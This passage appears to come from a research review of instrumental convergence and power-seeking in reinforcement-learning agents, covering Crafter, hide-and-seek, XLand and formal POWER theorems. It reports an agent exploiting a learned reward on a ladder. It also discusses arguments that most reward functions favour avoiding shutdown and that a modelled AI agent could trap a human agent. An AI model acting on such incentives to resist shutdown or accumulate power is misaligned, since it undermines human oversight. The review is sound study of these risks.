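The novelty seekers gathered wood and made tools more often than chance, but the image they see includes their inventory, so a new item is itself a new sight. They almost never placed a stone. RND rarely slept through a night, so it had little use for a shelter.

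### Tools on the way to something else

Agents in Minecraft-like games also acquire tools on the way to a final item, which seems an obvious case of instrumental acquisition by a lone agent. In Crafter, a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

But the player earns +1 for almost every step in that chain, so making a pickaxe is part of the task, much as closing doors was for the flying hiders in the small replication of hide-and-seek. A cleaner test would reward only the diamond, but it would be very hard. Even with these rewards, DreamerV2 made a stone pickaxe in 0.2% of episodes during its first million steps and never made an iron one.

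Rewarding intermediate steps can also change what the agent pursues. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and the learned function gave it some reward for being at the top of the ladder. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could keep collecting that reward, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. This behavior followed from the reward function, though it could be mistaken for a fixation on a resource. Crafter avoids the problem by rewarding each achievement only once per episode.

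### Seeking calm, or control

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, replaced the task reward with a reward for avoiding surprise. The reward is log p(s), where p(s) is the estimated probability of state s given the states the agent has seen so far in the episode. A state with probability 0.5 gives −0.7, and one with probability 0.01 gives −4.6. In a world full of disturbances, the agent has to act to keep its surroundings predictable.

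The paper illustrates the idea with a cartoon of a robot that builds a shelter from changing weather, but none of its experiments involves building. The closest experiment uses a maze called HauntedHouse, where enemies chase the agent but cannot follow it into a safe room. The doors on the way to that room are in different places each time, so searching for them increases surprise at first. The trained agent still searched for them, which makes going through them instrumental.

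With the surprise reward alone, the agent never explored enough to reach the room. It learned to do so only after the researchers added a count-based exploration bonus. The enemies made the room worth reaching from the first episode, but that did not help the agent find it. Slowly improving opponents may have helped agents discover shelter in hide-and-seek, as the exploration bonus did here.

Berseth and colleagues also found that novelty-seeking agents do badly in dangerous environments. In their robot simulations, these agents jumped off cliffs and pedestals because falling produces many new states. This is another reason to be careful with the novelty baselines in hide-and-seek. An agent rewarded for novelty has little reason to shut itself in, even when dangerous seekers are present.

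In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained lone agents in a fast version of Crafter to maximise empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can control what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about eight distinguishable outcomes from its current state has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent with two such outcomes has 1 bit, and a dead agent has none. One policy learns to reach states with high empowerment, and a second learns a range of skills to use from those states.

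With no reward from the game, the agents unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier reward-free method. They gathered wood and saplings, made tools, and avoided or killed zombies. Early in training, they also surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, which Ji and colleagues call building a house.

This is the most striking recent result with a lone agent, but most of it fails the first part of the test. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over the agent's inventory, so the agents were trained to have wood and to be able to turn it into different things. The house is a better candidate, but putting down a sapling also changes the inventory, and a skill may include that step only for that reason. A simpler reward for the skills, which encouraged exploration but no longer gave a valid estimate of empowerment,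 led to more than nine achievements, so exploration may explain much of the gathering.

As with the novelty bonus, the choice of variables determined what the agents pursued. In another environment, Ji and colleagues placed a simulated ant in an arena with a ball. The ant walked to the middle of the arena when they measured empowerment over all 42 numbers describing the scene, but walked to the ball when they used only the ball's position.

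In the same paper, Ji and colleagues briefly mention a run that is closer to the missing control, with a fixed threat and agents rewarded only for staying alive (+1 per step). They say the agents learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting. The agents left most of the tools alone. The paper gives no figures for this run and doesn't say whether swords would have helped the agents live longer or whether they survived by dodging.

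### Taking away the use

None of these studies tested whether acquisition weakens when the object becomes useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this in a small experiment where a language model agent had to cross a grid to a goal. In one version, a door blocked the way, and the agent reliably used a key to open it. Another version had the key but no door, and the agent still picked up the key in 17% of its trips.

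Most of the time, the agent did not collect a key it had no use for. The 17% is harder to interpret because the agent picks up the key automatically when it enters that square, so some pickups may have happened on the way to the goal. It would help to compare this figure with the share of trips that cross the same square when it is empty. The language model was also trained on many stories and game guides in which keys matter, so a habit of collecting them would not be surprising.

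### Starting and escalating

The disagreement about rivals is easier to understand if claims about how acquisition starts are separated from claims about how it escalates. Acquisition starts when an agent first learns to take an unrewarded object because it is useful. It escalates when further training leads the agent to take more objects, or other kinds of object, than its first solution needed.

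Agents probably don't need a learning opponent to start using tools and shelter. Results from Shelter Construction and Crafter suggest this, as does the seeker that climbed a ramp against a fixed hider. The lone harvester in the commons game also learned to look after its supply. In theorems on power-seeking, the incentive to seek power arises without any opponent, although *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that these theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's goals and situation.

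The lone agents did seem to need help with discovery. They had a reward for each blocked ray, rewards for intermediate achievements, easy starting positions or an exploration bonus. Rivals that start out unskilled also help, and they are convenient because nobody has to design that help. A fixed hazard can also provide some easy cases if it varies. On some nights in Crafter, for example, few zombies will happen to be near, and even a badly placed stone may be enough protection.

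The argument that learning opponents matter is much stronger for escalation. Under the hide-and-seek scoring, if a fort keeps the hiders hidden for 90% of the 144 scored steps, all the other objects together can add at most 28.8 points against a seeker that never learns, and most will add nothing. But if the fort's success leads the seekers to learn to climb in using ramps, and the hiders are then hidden only half the time, the hiders have a new reason to take the ramps, because locking them can win back up to 115 points.

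A fixed world can also keep an agent busy for a long time. Crafter's chain of tools leads from wood to iron, and DreamerV2 went on from simple tools to tunnels, bridges and plantations. But the chain ends at a point the designer chose. A designer could instead let the environment adapt, for example by sending more zombies whenever the agent's shelters hold. Baker and colleagues mention earlier work in which complex behaviour emerged as agents and environments adapted to each other. If such adaptation also led agents to take more and more objects, the important condition would be a threat that responds to success, and it would matter little whether the threat was another agent.

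Learning opponents also eventually stop giving each other new problems. Baker and colleagues expect that hide-and-seek in its present form will not produce strategies beyond the six already seen. Once the hiders have locked every box and ramp, no objects are left to take.

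## Whether the learned skills transfer to new tasks

A hider that drags a box into a doorway may have learned something general about boxes, such as that they block the view, or only a series of moves that wins hide-and-seek. Researchers can't tell which by watching the game, because both policies could play it equally well. A transfer test can help by giving the trained agent a new task with the same objects and comparing its performance with that of agents that never played the game.

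Hiders that could also use boxes for other purposes would be stronger evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis than hiders that can only hide.

### Five tests with the same objects

Baker and colleagues built five tests with the same observations, actions and types of object as hide-and-seek, but without the game itself.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of pretraining in hide-and-seek |
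|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, and remember how many went each way | Slightly worse than pretraining on novelty |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both baselines |
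| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter Construction | Shield a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as no pretraining, reached slightly later |

One baseline was an agent pretrained with the count-based novelty bonus, and the other had no pretraining. In four of the tests, all the agents continued learning in the new task, which is called fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Baker and colleagues reset the last layer of each pretrained network to random values. That layer turns the network's internal features into actions, so the agent kept what it had learned about processing and remembering observations but had to relearn how to choose actions.

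In Object Counting, the agent could not move, and Baker and colleagues froze its policy and trained only a small classifier to predict the answer from the agent's memory. The baseline without pretraining was a frozen network with random parameters. That network's memory still changes in response to what it observes, and the classifier can recover some of this information, so the baseline does better than a blank memory would.

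The tests place different demands on the agent. In Sequential Lock, for example, memory helps. An agent that remembers which boxes it has tried since its last success needs seven attempts on average to lock all four, while one that picks at random among the unlocked boxes needs ten. Each failed attempt may also mean climbing into another room.

Only Shelter Construction requires the agent to use boxes for a further purpose. In the other three fine-tuning tests, locking or placing a box is the task itself. Training on hide-and-seek gave no advantage in Shelter Construction, the test closest to instrumental use.

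### How much the differences mean

Agents pretrained in hide-and-seek came first in three of the five tests, but this is weak evidence that pretraining helps. If all three kinds of agent were equally good and the order were random, a given kind would come first in at least three tests about 21% of the time. The sizes of the differences matter more, and OpenAI acknowledges in its post that pretraining did not drastically improve the scores or the speed of learning.

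Baker and colleagues ran three seeds for each test, except Construction from Blueprint, which got six because its results varied more. They plotted averages with 90% confidence intervals. The usual 90% interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs, and about 0.8 with six. Three seeds are therefore enough to detect a large advantage, but not to establish a small one or to show that two similar curves are the same.

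The number of pretraining runs also matters. If every fine-tuning run started from the same saved hide-and-seek policy, the intervals would reflect variation in fine-tuning but not in hide-and-seek training. Another run of the original game might have produced a policy that transfers better or worse.

The novelty agents may have counted slightly better because their reward depended on where the boxes had been, so keeping track of the boxes helped them predict it. A hider has less need to track boxes, since it can often ignore one once it is locked.

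### Policies from different stages

Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned policies saved at each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. In Lock and Return, policies from the last stage did 20% better than policies from the first. This suggests that agents became better at remembering places over the six stages. However, the later policies had trained for hundreds of millions more games, and the extra practice at moving around might be enough to explain the improvement.

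Policies from later stages of training did not consistently score higher in the two construction tests. Comparing stages is more informative than comparing trained agents with untrained ones, because the first two stages shared the same game, network and objects, but agents only ran and chased in the first and built forts in the second. If building forts had taught agents a reusable skill with boxes, agents from the second stage onwards should have learned to place boxes faster than agents from the first.

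Pretraining helped in Construction from Blueprint, but if starting from an early policy helped about as much as starting from a late one, the benefit probably came from abilities that running and chasing already require, such as locating objects and steering towards them. With so few seeds, though, a modest benefit from fort building could have gone unnoticed.

Baker and colleagues also ran zero-shot tests, in which they put trained agents into hide-and-seek games with more hiders, ramps and boxes without retraining them. According to OpenAI, the network can accept extra objects because it processes each one separately and ignores their order. But the seekers and the reward stay the same, so these tests measure whether a policy can handle a larger version of the game, not whether an agent would use a box for anything other than hiding.

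### Why shelter building did not carry over

Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills are entangled, which makes them hard to fine-tune. On this account, the network learned box pushing together with fleeing, watching for seekers and working with teammates, and has no separate part for moving a box to a chosen place, so changing one of these skills disturbs the others. They conjecture that the three successes came from reused features, and that doing better in the other two tests would have required reusing skills, which is harder. OpenAI adds that the agent can clearly place boxes precisely, since it does so in its own game, but can't apply that skill elsewhere after a small amount of training.

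Alternatively, the policy may build only when it detects signs of seekers. Nothing in Shelter Construction resembles a seeker, and the object that needs protection is a cylinder, so the skill could be intact but inactive. This would also be a kind of entanglement, but a narrower one, with the distinct prediction that putting a seeker in the room should bring the skill back.

Two less interesting explanations are also possible. Resetting the last layer may have destroyed much of the skill before the test began, because an agent that knows where a box should go still has to relearn which outputs move its body. The test may also have left little room for pretraining to help, because its quick feedback makes it easy to learn from scratch. Pretraining is more useful when an untrained agent would almost never find the reward.

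Researchers could better test whether building depends on seekers by taking hiders from the fort-building stage and putting them, with their weights unchanged, on an ordinary map with no seekers. If the hiders still built forts, the absence of seekers could not explain the result in Shelter Construction. If they stopped, researchers could then fine-tune agents in Shelter Construction with and without a motionless seeker in view.

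In the first of these tests, a hider facing away from where the seekers would be can't distinguish the map from an ordinary one, so it may start building in both. Building in the first few seconds would show only that the policy doesn't need to see a seeker at that moment. The hiders' behaviour after they had looked around and found no seekers would be more informative, although they might stop building simply because a game without seekers was new to them. A seeker that never moves would be a useful control.

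Making the boxes useless, for example by letting seekers see through them, would test whether hiders build out of habit. If hiders kept building, they would not be responding to whether the boxes worked, at least within one game. That result would fit both explanations of the failed transfer, since a skill that is entangled or tied to seekers can also be a habit.

### Unfamiliar games and worlds

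The hide-and-seek agents had practised only one game, and Baker and colleagues expected skills to generalise better if agents had to use them in more contexts. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tried this on a large scale. It introduced XLand, a simulated 3D space that generates both worlds and games. Each player receives a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, and earns a reward of 1 on every step when the goal is met. Other players' goals may be the same, opposing or unrelated.

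Their most relevant test put an agent in a kind of world that training never produced, where its target stood on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, held the slab in place with a gadget that freezes objects for five seconds, and walked up. The slab carried no reward, so this is instrumental use of an object in an unfamiliar situation.

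It is less clear how general the skill was. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving things around when stuck. The agent's own prediction of reward rose sharply once the slab was in place, which suggests that it recognised a usable ramp, but recognising one is easier than planning to make one. The agent also failed in tasks that required several ramps, as one would expect if it depended on lucky throws. If one throw in ten landed well, two in a row would do so one time in a hundred. In another task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out, and its training had never included places that agents couldn't leave.

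XLand also provides evidence on denial. Players can carry a gadget that tags another player, removing it from the game for three seconds and then returning it to its starting position. Goals concern objects, floors and what players can see, so tagging earns no reward in itself. Agents still tended to tag players holding an object related to their own goal, which looks like a general rule for keeping hold of useful things, learned over many goals. They did this whatever the other player intended to do with the object, so they probably also tagged players that were no threat.

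In one test, an agent could complete its task with either of two equally distant spheres, and the other player wanted one of them. Later versions of the agent more often chose the sphere the other player didn't want, so more training did not make the agents more combative in every situation. Agents that have learned to exclude rivals may therefore do so less when another object would work equally well, which fits the finding from the food-gathering games that exclusion depends on scarcity.

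Training excluded hide-and-seek but included games where one player had to see another. Stooke and colleagues tested 13 versions of the agent, saved at different times, in all 169 pairings. For a while, later versions became the best hiders while the earliest version remained the best seeker. Then the seekers improved while the hiders did not, and the side making progress switched several more times. Because these versions never trained against each other, alternating progress does not by itself show that each side was learning from the other. In OpenAI's experiment, the evidence for such learning is the content of the strategies. For example, hiders moved ramps out of reach soon after seekers began to climb them.

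Fine-tuning gave much larger gains in XLand than in OpenAI's five tests. On a set of hand-made XLand tasks, agents trained from scratch for 100 million steps reached 9% of the maximum possible score, and in most tasks they scored nothing. The pretrained agent reached 39% without further training and 77% after 100 million steps of fine-tuning. Differences in how the tests give reward may explain part of this gap. An XLand agent gets no reward until it meets its whole goal, so an untrained agent has little to learn from, whereas Shelter Construction gives reward for every blocked ray.

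The XLand agents trained with other players, in varied worlds and with varied goals, so these results can't be attributed to rivals alone. Variety and the choice of tasks also mattered. In runs of 20 billion steps, performance fell by about 65% when the researchers stopped adjusting the training tasks to the agents' progress.

### Unfamiliar partners

Learned skills can also fail to transfer when the environment stays the same but the other players change. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces more than 80 tests for this. Agents train in an environment for as long as the researcher likes, then enter it again with unfamiliar players and can't learn any further. Some tests add a few unfamiliar players to a group of trained agents, and others place a few trained agents among a majority of unfamiliar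 players.

High training scores often overstated how well agents would do in new settings. In two coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well as self-interested agents when they played among themselves. They did much worse with unfamiliar agents, because they had trained only with cooperators and had not learned to respond to exploitation.

Melting Pot includes a version of the commons game in which a single player can defend a room of apples, and another in which defending it takes two. Agents that learned to guard a room against familiar rivals could face strangers that attack more often or never attack. If the agents fired just as often at harmless strangers, their guarding would look more like a fixed habit than a response to a threat.

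Another result from the suite supports the view that slowly improving rivals help agents discover a strategy. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents directly against the fixed players in a test, expecting these agents to set an upper limit on the score. Agents from self-play sometimes did better, both in a rock-paper-scissors game and in King of the Hill, where teams compete to control an area. The fixed players were strong from the start, and the agents that trained against them had trouble learning anything. In self-play, the opponents started out weak and improved together. However, control of the hill is the goal of King of the Hill, not a means to something else.

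Melting Pot can't test whether agents would use familiar objects for a new purpose. Policies trained in one of its worlds do not carry over to another, because the observations and actions can differ. Melting Pot also excludes games that involve physics. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still assumes that agents already know the world.

### More recent tests

Later work supports the idea that varied training helps transfer, but mostly for skills other than resource acquisition. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play in zero-sum games and found that specialists in one game also did well in unfamiliar games that needed similar skills. A model trained on several games averaged 59.5% over six games, compared with 52.9% for the best specialist. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) treats transfer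 to tasks left out of training as the standard way to judge agents trained on varied tasks, but its tasks are battles between teams of soldiers in the video game StarCraft.

Robots trained to move objects have shown broad transfer. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) trained one agent to set goals by rearranging objects on a table and another to reach those goals. The second agent could then handle many goals and objects it had never seen, without more training. Training against a rival can therefore help produce a general skill with objects. But the reward depended directly on where the objects ended up, so the result is poor evidence about whether agents learn to acquire objects as a means to another goal.

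Skills learned by practising with objects do not always transfer, even between closely related tasks. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) used towers of blocks to train models that process images and text. One task was to judge whether a tower was stable, which depended on the sideways offset of the top block. Another task depended on the same offset, but models trained on one task improved only slightly on the other. The models had no rivals, so narrow transfer is not limited to skills learned through competition.

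*Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) includes a Crafter-like survival game for any number of players, with the same rules as the single-player game for gathering resources, making tools and fighting enemies. Researchers could use it to test directly whether training in competition transfers to tool use. They could train some agents among rivals and others alone, give both groups the same amount of experience, and then have every agent play alone in new worlds, with rewards only for survival. This would show whether agents trained among rivals still gather stone and build shelter when no other player can take anything from them.

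## What theories of power-seeking predict

Most of the experiments described so far used one reward function or a few related ones. Theorists can instead fix an environment and consider every reward function an agent could have in it, as Turner and colleagues did when they proved that optimal policies tend to seek power. Their proof applies to environments with a finite number of states and doesn't require rival agents, scarce resources or learning.

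### How POWER works

Their measure, POWER, builds on the optimal value V*_R(s, γ), which is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s when the reward function is R. POWER averages this value over many reward functions, after two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = average over R of [(1 − γ)/γ] · [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent can expect if it acts optimally, and it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

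The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. If it can choose between two states on its next move and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, and with n such states it is n/(n + 1).

Extra options soon add very little to POWER. Going from one state to two raises it by 0.17, but going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.01. With these rewards, an agent has good reason to get a few options but hardly any to keep accumulating them. When good outcomes are rare, extra options keep more of their value. For example, if each state has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, the eleventh state adds almost as much as the second.

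### Two doors

A small example shows why most reward functions favour keeping options open. An agent stands in front of two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to room A. The right door leads to a hall, and from there to room B, C or D. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there forever. A very patient agent cares only about the room it ends up in, so it chooses the one with the highest reward.

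The argument compares reward functions by swapping rewards between rooms:

1. Take any reward function that makes the left door best. Room A must have the highest reward.
2. Swap the rewards of rooms A and B and change nothing else. Room B now has the highest reward, so the right door is best.
3. Swapping again restores the original function, so no two functions can turn into the same one. Every function that favours the left door has its own partner that favours the right door.
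4. The functions that favour the left door therefore cannot outnumber those that favour the right. Swapping A with C or D gives two more partners, which puts the right door well ahead.

Four different rewards can go into the four rooms in 24 ways. Room A gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the right door is best in the other 18. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is best with probability 3/4.

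Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. They compare sets of long-run outcomes, such as staying in one state or cycling through several. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, and the sets don't share states with each other or with the remaining outcomes, an optimal agent tends to end up in the larger one. They define "tends to" by taking any reward function, listing all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states, and counting how many favour each set.

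The best-known application is to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state, while a running agent can end up in many others, so most reward functions favour staying on. The same applies in the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and surviving leaves thousands of outcomes possible. These results cover only where agents end up, so a robot may still pass through a spot where it would not choose to stay.

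The discount factor γ matters in the two-door example because the agent has to cross the hall first. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the right door is best with probability 1/2 + γ/4. This is 50% when only the next step counts (γ = 0), 72.5% at γ = 0.9, and close to 75% as γ approaches 1.

### One reward instead of many

If the designer puts a reward of 1 in room A and none elsewhere, the left door is optimal at every γ, even though the building is the same. Turner and colleagues give a similar example in which rewarding a single state makes the direction with fewer options optimal. The theorem still holds because it concerns the other places where the designer could have put the reward, and three of the four rooms are behind the right door.

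The theorem is therefore most useful to someone who knows the environment but not the reward. Researchers who run a training experiment know both. To predict whether hiders will build a fort, they only need to know whether a fort keeps hiders out of sight for longer than the alternatives, not what most reward functions favour.

Optimal behaviour also does not always lead to the state with more POWER. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going to that state is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is a mean over reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can outweigh small losses under most.

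Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They extrapolate from their results about keeping options open. Those results concern a single agent that sees the full state of its environment, whereas hide-and-seek has several players who each see only part of theirs.

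### Agents that are not optimal

Trained networks are rarely optimal, so a theory covering only optimal agents would be of limited use. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. Turner argues that useful training processes often have this property. He also proves a lower bound on the strength of the tendency, showing that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking as more power is at stake.

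In the two-door example, agents can tend to take the right door without being optimal. Suppose training finds the best room in 60% of runs and otherwise produces an agent that picks a door at random. The agent then takes the right door in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65% of runs, compared with 75% for optimal agents. The result would not apply to an agent that always went left whatever the rewards, because that agent would not be retargetable.

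That exception matters for the experiments with boxes and ramps. If the right door opened only after 20 correct moves in a row, training might settle on the left door for nearly every reward function, because the agent would hardly ever reach the rooms on the right. Experiments are needed to tell whether a training process can be redirected towards outcomes that take many steps, and the hide-and-seek ablations suggest that the answer can depend on the batch size and on the information the critic receives.

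Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár build on the same model to address trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that these theorems all assume agents that maximise, or have been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards.

Turner has become more critical of part of the framework. In a later note on his work with Jacob Stavrianos, he calls it a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. He thinks reward often works more like a learning rate for each piece of data, since it determines how training changes the network. An agent trained with a reward for room A may go left out of habit, without representing the reward. If so, a theorem about what is optimal for a reward function predicts behaviour only to the extent that training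 produces behaviour that does well on that function.

### When one agent's options cost another

The single-agent theorems still apply when other agents are present, as long as those agents' policies stay fixed. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, 2021) redefines POWER for games with several players, whose strategies can change. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect by choosing its best actions against the others' current strategies, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

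They then proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWERs add up to at least that total. The sum equals that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, illustrates this. If two beginners both always play rock, either could win every round by switching to paper. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, and their POWERs add up to 2, although their actual rewards add up to 0. If both instead choose at random among the three moves, neither makes a mistake the other can exploit, so neither can expect more than 0 and their total POWER falls to 0.

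Stavrianos and Turner take this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents improve, which could explain why only fairly capable agents compete for it. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a steady decline. If one beginner learns to play paper against the other's rock, it wins every round, yet their total power is still 2, because the loser could now win by playing scissors. Two learners can cycle like this for a long time without power becoming scarcer.

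The theorem also covers only games in which each player acts once and the players' interests are completely opposed, whereas food-gathering games have many steps and mixed motives. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that games with identical rewards are the opposite extreme, where all players can have maximum power at once, but they leave the cases in between to future work.

### Two agents in a maze

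Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, studied one such case in a maze with 31 open cells. One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI. H first learned an optimal policy for each of many random reward functions, before A began optimising. They then froze H's policies, and A learned the best response to each, using random reward functions of its own. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other.

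Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions, then measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Discount factor | Agents can pass through each other | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four settings, even when the agents could pass through each other and so could not get in each other's way. They could still conflict because each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions. A could therefore lower H's reward just by going where A preferred to be. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other's reward, and the correlation over all 961 joint positions would have been zero. Part of the conflict therefore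 comes from the assumption that each agent has preferences about everything, including the other's position.

Stopping the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. When short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) could share a cell, H had a POWER of 0.680 with A beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with A at a junction further off, where A had more options. When they couldn't, these figures were 0.640 and 0.651, because A stood in H's way. Both agents did worse when they were next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart, and the correlation became less negative.

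At γ = 0.99, A's POWER was highest when H was in the maze's dead-end corridor and A was close enough to use the new rule to shut it in. Harris and Suo add that signs of this option appeared quite abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they give no data to support this.

This is the closest the theory comes to the exclusion seen in food-gathering games. It also qualifies the idea that long horizons cause conflict, because without blocking, the far-sighted agents' interests were less opposed than the short-sighted agents'. Patience increased A's interest in controlling H only once A had a way to do so.

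Harris overstates the case in calling the experiments direct evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis. The calculations show what positions are worth on average over random goals, but not how often A would trap H when pursuing a particular goal. The set-up also favours A, which adapts to H while H can't respond. If H kept learning, as every agent did in hide-and-seek and the commons game, it could learn to stay out of the corridor after being trapped repeatedly.

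### When power is rivalrous

Agents don't always have to compete for power. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza together are so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them can get any pizza by suggesting it, so they all have complete power at the same time. If they want different toppings and won't give way, one friend can have the power to decide only if the others lack the power to prevent it.

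In the apple patches, agents' interests conflict because apples are scarce, and an agent can use a gate or a beam to keep its rival from getting them. Even when apples are plentiful, an agent with a beam can make its rival collect far fewer apples without gaining any itself, so it can reduce another agent's options without adding to its own.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants in gridworlds with more than one simulated human. An assistant that maximised one human's empowerment, or control over the environment, could significantly reduce another's. The assistant was not seeking power for itself, and a study that measured only the assistant's own options would have missed the harm.

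Power can become concentrated even when agents share a reward. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that teams trained only on task reward can come to depend on a single member, whose failure or hostility would ruin the result for everyone. That agent has power over its teammates, but may have acquired it simply because the division of labour was efficient.

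### Options that cannot be ranked

Suppose the agent in front of the two doors finds a key that opens three more rooms without closing off any it could already enter. Taking the key can't make it worse off. Tarsney proves a general version of this without assuming a stream of rewards. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with goals drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. The agent is more likely to pick a choice that makes available everything another does and more. If that choice expands what the agent can bring about in every direction, the agent will almost certainly pick it, and would accept a small risk to get it.

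Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to expanding all of an agent's abilities, though he acknowledges that this is an idealisation. Most choices involve a trade-off. In the apple-patch example, the agent gives up 20 steps of picking to close the gate, so it loses some options it would have had by leaving the gate open. Some pairs of choices can't be ranked by power at all.

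His proof uses a choice between two abilities, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. One ability lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dislikes the fourth is certain to get a good outcome if it rules out the bad one, but has only a 5/6 chance if it boosts a good one. An agent that wants just one of the four has a 1/3 chance of getting it by ruling out another outcome and a 1/2 chance by boosting the one it wants. A random agent's likely preference therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, which no general measure of power can determine.

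Which objects give an agent more power also depends on the kind of goal it has. A hider needs to avoid being seen, so it gets the most from objects that prevent this, such as boxes in doorways and ramps locked away. An agent that needs a diamond gets little from a barricade but a lot from a pickaxe.

Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive under almost any goal. He expects it to predict much less among many agents of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Most of the training games in which agents seized objects or territory are of this second kind. An exception is the commons run in which only one of twelve agents had the beam, and that agent did claim a territory.

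### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis often conflate the two. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

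The training games are an unusual place to study this gap because their agents have no such scruples unless the reward or training instills them. The gap still exists there, but because agents may never discover the useful act during training. Hiders trained with the masked critic, for example, didn't learn to lock ramps.

Thorstad also criticises counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the two-door example, replacing room A with ten equally dull rooms would make the left door best for 10/13 of random reward functions, or about 77%, up from 25%.

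If this result is right, there is an easy way to make agents harmless, so the threat would not last. One could reply that an agent would see the ten dull rooms as much the same, but that means giving up on counting states as a guide, and then the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show much. One could instead count only the differences that rewards are likely to track, but that requires knowledge of the rewards, which the argument was supposed to do without.

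In hide-and-seek, for example, the reward depends on who can see whom, so thousands of box arrangements are worth the same to the hiders. Counting each arrangement as a separate outcome would greatly exaggerate the value of being able to move boxes.

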